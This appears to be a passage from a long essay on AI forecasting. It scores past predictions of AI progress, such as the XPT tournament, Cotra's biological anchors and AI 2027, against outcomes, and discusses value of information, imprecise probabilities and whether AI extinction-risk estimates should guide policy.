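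| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probability for the combination would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast language models improved. If a single surprise explains all of them, the evidence is closer to that from one question, and on each question the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'.

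The participants didn't underestimate technology in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide companies would capture from the air in 2024. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, or 32 times as much, and the experts' was 0.60 million, or 60 times as much. The experts' error is nearly twice the superforecasters' on an ordinary scale, but the errors are similar on a logarithmic scale, at 1.8 orders of magnitude for the experts and 1.5 for the superforecasters.

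Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecast of no change does very well on such questions until an event occurs, as the 1-in-1,000 example shows. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm.

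### The inputs to the biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 model can't be scored yet, since its median was 2052, but its inputs can be compared with later data. The largest known error is in the efficiency of algorithms. Cotra's projection amounts to an improvement of 0.10 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, while Epoch AI later estimated about 0.4 and Kwa's 2026 model assumes 0.7. From 2020 to 2026, a rate of 0.4 would make algorithms 30 to 60 times as efficient as Cotra projected. The model has all inputs combined improving by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so that difference equals about four years of progress.

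Cotra's projections for prices and spending imply that training compute would grow by about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year after 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. These figures do not yet conflict, because Cotra also expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025, so only growth after that can test her slower rate.

In an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with the XPT's forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms. On the inputs that could be checked, Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 had already shown that the XPT's forecasts for 2024 were inaccurate, even though participants made them two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date. The record cost of a training run can't fall, so if a forecast of it for 2024 was already wrong in 2023, the forecast must have been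 too low.

Hadshar also ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs. This gave a 60% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2100, compared with 78% using Cotra's own inputs. The superforecasters' overall views were even more sceptical, which suggests that they doubted the model as well as Cotra's inputs.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for a single year resolve sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were more bullish than most forecasters.

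| Quantity at the end of 2025 | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
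| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Which forecast was worst depends on the scale. In percentage points, the Cybench forecast missed by 20 and the public concern forecast by only 1.4. As a ratio, the public concern forecast was too high by a factor of 3.2, while the revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 and the Cybench forecast by a factor of only 1.3. Because Cybench scores can't exceed 100%, odds suit them better than ratios, and in odds the Cybench forecast was too low by a factor of 2.8.

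The survey's starting value for revenue included an outdated number for OpenAI, and the correct total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two to three times a year, which Epoch AI calculated would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected starting value. Revenue actually grew 4.8 times.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in several areas. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, but three decisions by one company are a very small sample.

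Cotra made ten forecasts for 2026 in January and scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five fields, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance.

| Field | 80% task and its status on 13 August | 20% task and its status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
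| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an outstanding game of this kind: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

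Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities have held up well so far. She gave five tasks an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year, and gave others a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, about four of the 80% tasks and one of the 20% tasks should be done by then. By August, two or three of the 80% tasks were done, along with perhaps one of the 20% tasks. Even if AI completes all five 80% tasks, that would be consistent with her probabilities, since it would happen about a third of the time if they were correct and the tasks were independent.

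The mathematics result depended heavily on wording. AI systems had proved new theorems, but several people told Cotra that the systems could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. She counted the forecast as beaten in spirit because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics. She also noted that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work.

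### The pace of *AI 2027* and its authors' medians

*AI 2027* described a detailed path, so its forecasters grade it by how fast reality follows that path. If the scenario reaches a benchmark score after 12 months and reality takes 16, reality is moving at 75% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used roughly 65%. In August 2026 the forecasters put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after its start would take between 27 and 34 months.

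That is a good result for a scenario that many critics considered far too fast, but the people who wrote it also graded it. They dropped some older predictions between the two assessments, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, so part of the rise from 65% may come from measuring different things. The pace for research speed-up looks slow partly because they now think AI was helping less at the start than they had assumed. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which barely rose in one survey. They also judged that China had not consolidated its AI companies into a national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026.

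Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecasts have moved more than the pace suggests. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was 2032. About three months later they were mid-2028 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project attributed the change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The medians moved slightly earlier again in August, and METR's assessment prompted another move earlier in November.

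Revisions can't be scored in the same way because they are not outcomes, but a long series of revisions in one direction would suggest that a forecaster was reacting too slowly to the evidence. Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Lifland's medians moved later and then earlier, from 2030 for a superhuman coder in April 2025 to 2032 for the slightly easier automated coder, and then back to 2030. Cotra's moved from 2050 to 2040 in 2022.

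### Intervals and correlated outcomes

Few of these forecasts came with intervals that we can now check against outcomes. Cotra's model gave no range for the rate of algorithmic progress. The original *AI 2027* model had an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the first doubling of time horizons, and the later estimates of 4 and 4.5 months fall well inside it. In December 2025 Lifland's 80% interval for an automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so an arrival in early 2027 would fall just outside it.

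If the probabilities published in the XPT are the chances of AI doing at least as well as it did, three of the four AI outcomes fell in the fastest-progress tenth of the superforecasters' distributions. Only the Olympiad result fell in that tenth of the experts' distributions. An 80% interval from the superforecasters would therefore have missed three of the four outcomes, and one from the experts would have missed one.

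For a well-calibrated group, the chance of at least three such surprises in four independent questions is about 0.4%. If the four outcomes always moved together, it would be 10%. When every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, n of them carry roughly as much information about a shared bias as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, four outcomes are worth about 1.3. The superforecasters probably did underestimate AI in 2022, but the four results can't show whether their intervals are too narrow in general, or whether they will underestimate AI again.

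Luck also has a large effect on scores for larger sets of questions. In its 2023 analysis, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, a score that critics had called close to chance. When it simulated outcomes using the community's forecasts as the true probabilities, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation treated the questions as independent, and correlation between them would make the scores vary more.

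The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Under the log score, the experts will score 2.2 higher than the superforecasters on this question if he has, and less than 0.1 lower if he has not.

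## Acting on a wide distribution

Governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on AI safety long before anyone can check most of these forecasts, and the estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thought it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure was 10% to 20%, said that anyone who gives such numbers is making a wild guess.

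### When one number is enough

Suppose pressing a button pays $80 on a win and costs $20 on a loss, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, as with the biased coins earlier. At the mean chance of 25%, a press gains 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, at which a press would seem to lose $11 on average.

The mean gives the right answer here. A press loses $19 on average if the chance is 1% and gains $29 if it is 49%, and the average of these two results is a gain of $5. With fixed stakes, the expected gain is p × $100 − $20, which is linear in p, so its average depends only on the mean of p. Any distribution with a mean of 25% gives the same $5, however wide it is.

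The mean is no longer enough to decide what to do if the player can press the same button twice. After one loss, the chance that the button is the good one falls from 50% to 34%, and the chance of winning the next press falls to 17%. The player should then stop, because the break-even point is 20%. After a win, the chance of winning again is 48%. A player who presses again only after a win gains $12 on average, compared with $10 for pressing twice regardless. If the player knew that the chance was exactly 25%, they would learn nothing from the first press.

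### What finding out is worth

A player who could find out which button it was before pressing would press only the good one, gaining $29 half the time, or $14.50 on average. The average gain without this information is $5, so the information is worth up to $9.50, an amount economists call the value of information.

Froolow's main advice to funders in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* relies on this idea. If the risk is probably low but may be very high, a policy designed for the average risk may suit neither case. Froolow compares it to a shop that orders trousers for the average number of legs per person, 1.97, and sells none. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of AI's economic benefit to avoid losing control of it. In a low-risk world, they might treat AI as they treat natural pandemics, with little preparation and a large response if one occurs. Froolow suggests that finding out which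 world we live in could avoid spending trillions of dollars on unnecessary protections.

In the discussion of the essay, Froolow described a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance and all others have a 1% chance. These figures average about 10% if there is an 18% chance that Smith did the wiring.

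Suppose a fire would cost $400,000, and rewiring costs $30,000 and lowers the risk to 1%. Counting only the next year, rewiring prevents an expected loss of 9% × $400,000 = $36,000, so an owner who knows only the average risk should rewire. An owner who finds out who did the wiring can skip the rewiring 82% of the time, which saves about $24,500 on average. A reliable inspection is worth paying for if it costs less than that.

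The equivalent inspection for AI is harder to identify. In the essay's summary, Froolow writes that the most informative question is whether humanity could stop an AI with substantial resources from taking over, but in the conclusion Froolow writes that it is whether alignment is easy.

The answer also has to come in time to be useful. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon settled whether it would. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts this with the risk of nuclear war, which more observation is unlikely to settle. They think the risk of catastrophic misalignment is more like the asteroid risk, because research can test the assumptions behind it.

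In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) expects those answers to come too late and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The house inspection would be worth $4,900 instead of $24,500 if the inspector had only a one in five chance of finishing before the owner had to decide. Research that will probably finish too late can still be worth funding, but waiting for it is a poor reason to postpone precautions.

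### One risk, many distributions

A wide spread of probabilities does not by itself make research valuable. The reader who objected to Froolow's low-risk worlds pointed out that a single 10% risk can be split up in many ways. Suppose someone picks an urn at random and then draws a ball from it. Drawing a dangerous ball loses 100 units, and taking a precaution loses 5 units but removes the danger completely. The table gives the value of learning which urn was picked before deciding on the precaution. The last two columns cover a different kind of safety work, which halves the odds of a bad result at one of the two stages.

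| The same 10% risk, by urn | Value of learning which urn (units) | Fall in risk from halving the odds of a dangerous ball (percentage points) | Fall in risk from halving the odds of the riskier urn (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 9.9%, 50% chance of 10.1% | 0 | 4.7 | 0.03 |
| 50% chance of 1%, 50% chance of 19% | 2 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 90% chance of 0.1%, 10% chance of 99.1% | 4.4 | 0.1 | 4.7 |

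In the top row, learning which urn it is has no value, because the precaution is worth taking either way. In the bottom row, halving the odds of a dangerous ball barely helps, because it only lowers the risk in the bad urn from 99.1% to 98.2%. Halving the odds of getting the bad urn cuts the overall risk almost in half.

A wide spread can therefore make safety work look futile or promising, depending on what the spread represents. Suppose three-quarters of experts think that alignment is nearly hopeless and a quarter think that it is easy. If they disagree about a fixed fact of nature, safety work may change little. But if alignment is easy for a few rich developers with large safety teams and hopeless for everyone else, a policy that affects who builds AGI could be very valuable. Froolow's survey answers fit both interpretations, so the large share of low-risk worlds is not evidence that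 safety work is a poor investment.

Some decisions don't depend on the spread or the exact mean. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.5%, a decision-maker doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 50%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues similarly that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent research and precautions. The essay leaves open which precautions to take, and the risk estimate still matters for those that are worthwhile only at higher risks. A decision-maker also needs to know how much each precaution would lower the risk, since one that lowers it from 10% to 9.9% has a small benefit even though the risk is large.

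### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base any decisions on estimates of extinction risk, though they don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise.

Their first complaint is that the estimates have no foundation. An insurer can work out a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. No one has seen an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe either, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates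 for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record on other questions is no reason to trust a forecaster on extinction. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for there to be a 95% chance that the better forecaster gets the better log score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

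Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same set, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the log score, or about 1,100 if every question had a true probability below 1%. Such a tournament is conceivable, but skill at predicting rare accidents might not carry over to predicting extinction.

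They suspect that published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting, and there is little evidence to correct them. The log score also gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of zero if the event happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose the higher end of their range. In a footnote, they add that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their range, when their "true belief" may be closer to the median. This is a good reason not to read the mean as a typical view, but a policymaker still needs the mean for a decision with fixed stakes, as with the button.

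Their objection about legitimacy would stand even if forecasts improved somewhat. A government that restricts what people may do has to justify itself to them, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% estimate of the risk could seem to justify halting AI development. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is.

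In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this approach resilience and contrasts it with "the false comfort of prediction". In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor did not address the figure and again argued for resilience, through human oversight, AI-assisted defence against attacks, and plans for recovering from them.

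### Events that nobody has listed

Grossi uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about the numbers. It relies on a distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew in the early 20th century between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where the odds are unknown or undefined. Grossi argues that AI involves uncertainty about both which outcomes are possible and what a given policy would lead to. New technologies have often surprised the people closest to them. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones.

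*Dark Speculation* (2025) likewise argues that nobody can fully list the relevant events for frontier AI, so probabilities lose much of their meaning. It still proposes imagining catastrophes systematically and assigning a loss and a probability to each, but these estimates cover only the catastrophes that somebody has thought of.

### Ranges of probability

A forecaster who cannot defend a single probability can give a range, such as 1% to 49%. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. The range assigns no weights to the probabilities within it, so it has no mean, unlike the original button, where 1% and 49% were equally likely and the mean was 25%.

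The forecaster then needs a new decision rule. The economist Truman Bewley proposed one, which Xing (2021) applies to a communication game in *Language games under Knightian uncertainty about types*. Under this rule, a person prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in the range. If the chance of winning is between 25% and 49%, the person prefers to press the button. If it is between 1% and 49%, the expected result of pressing ranges from a loss of $19 to a gain of $29, so the person prefers neither choice. A more permissive test, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best at some probability in the range, so it allows both choices when the range is 1% to 49%.

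This indecision can lead someone to give up guaranteed money. Suppose a second button, tied to the same event, costs $75 on a win and pays $25 on a loss. Pressing both buttons gains $5 whatever happens. But each button loses money on average at some probabilities in the range, so someone who considers them one at a time may turn down both and miss the $5.

A cautious person could instead choose the option with the best worst case. This rule always gives an answer, but a person following it would also reject each button when the buttons are offered separately, and the rule's answers depend entirely on one end of the range. Such a person would buy the precaution that costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the range were 0.001% to 6%, but not if it were 0.001% to 4%. The forecaster is probably least able to defend the top of the range.

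*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. For example, if a player has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because the player knows of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. A probability based only on the visible sides would be 1/3.

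Two experts who both say 25% for extinction could therefore mean very different things. One might think the evidence is complete, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%. The other might have almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Knowing the difference helps a policymaker decide whether to fund research. But anyone who has to place a bet still needs to turn Belief and Plausibility into one number. The second expert's 25% comes from ignoring the unknown part, and splitting that part evenly between extinction and safety would give almost 50%.

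Lohn acknowledges that the standard rules for combining experts' judgments can conflict. Suppose one expert is 15% certain that a catastrophe will happen and 85% certain that it won't, while another is 20% certain that it will and 80% certain that it won't. One rule gives a combined Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%, while another gives 4.2% for both. Lohn's practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on these rules, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

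### Choosing without a number

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to take precautions. If it rejects a precaution that imposes a loss of 5 units but would certainly prevent a loss of 100, it acts as if it put the risk of the larger loss below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the precaution also restricts people's freedom, but counting that as a further loss of 10 units only raises the threshold to 15%. They can avoid this comparison only by holding that no number of units can represent the loss of freedom. They come close to this when they write that it is unclear how to quantify the violation of a liberal principle.

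Policies that help in every scenario avoid the problem, but there are not enough of them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe measures, including open releases of AI models, that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is reasonable for someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, but much less so for someone who gives it a 50% chance. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their 2024 essay replied that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to be confident of that claim too, and that policies should also work if the risk is high.

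Stating probabilities as numbers also makes it easier to check whether they are consistent. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the power grid at 1%, and the chance of extinction after such an attack at one in a thousand. The last two figures imply that the chance of extinction from AI is at least one in 100,000, ten times the first figure. This inconsistency would be hard to notice if the three estimates were given as "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying".

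These replies give good reasons to use probabilities when thinking through a decision, but they do much less to answer the objection about legitimacy. An official who needs a rough figure to compare two policies is still not entitled to present 10% to the public as a scientific finding.

### Reporting a wide forecast

A forecaster can make such misuse less likely by publishing more than one number. The earlier forecast of catastrophe, for example, has a median of 0.1%, a mean of about 1%, a 5th percentile of 0.002% and a 95th percentile of 4.2%. A reader who sees only the median will accept bets that are ten times too generous, and one who sees only the mean will not know that the forecaster thinks the risk is probably much lower. The forecaster should also say what the percentiles refer to, such as how hard alignment is, because a spread that nobody could narrow or influence cannot guide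 research. For a quantity such as training compute, the mean may come mostly from the far tail, so it helps to give the mean both with and without a stated upper limit.

Readers also need to know which inputs the forecaster treated as independent. In the earlier six-step chain, correlation alone raised the estimated risk nearly sixfold. Publishing one result with independent inputs and another with strongly correlated ones would show how much the forecast depends on this assumption.

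A risk estimate should also state what it assumes people will do. A 5% estimate could assume no further effort on safety or a large effort that succeeds, and these assumptions support opposite policies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) made some of its assumptions explicit by asking for many of its forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress. This lets readers partly separate the risk due to rapid progress from the risk that exists anyway.

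Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, not to stop publishing. That includes separating a model's output from the forecaster's own adjustments, as Lifland did when he published both the model's dates and his own, later dates. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, observes that some people report what their model of the world implies, while others first allow for things they may have failed to imagine. When someone in the first group says 90%, those in the second hear an absurd claim to know the future, and the two groups argue about overconfidence instead of AI. Ngo suggests saying "90% on my inside view" and stating that the figure leaves out this allowance.

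Allowing for model error can raise or lower a risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that their model is badly wrong, and would put the risk at 10% in that case. If the model gives a risk of 90%, the overall estimate is 66%. If the model gives 0.2%, the overall estimate is 3.1%, and more than 95% of that comes from the forecaster's 10% guess.
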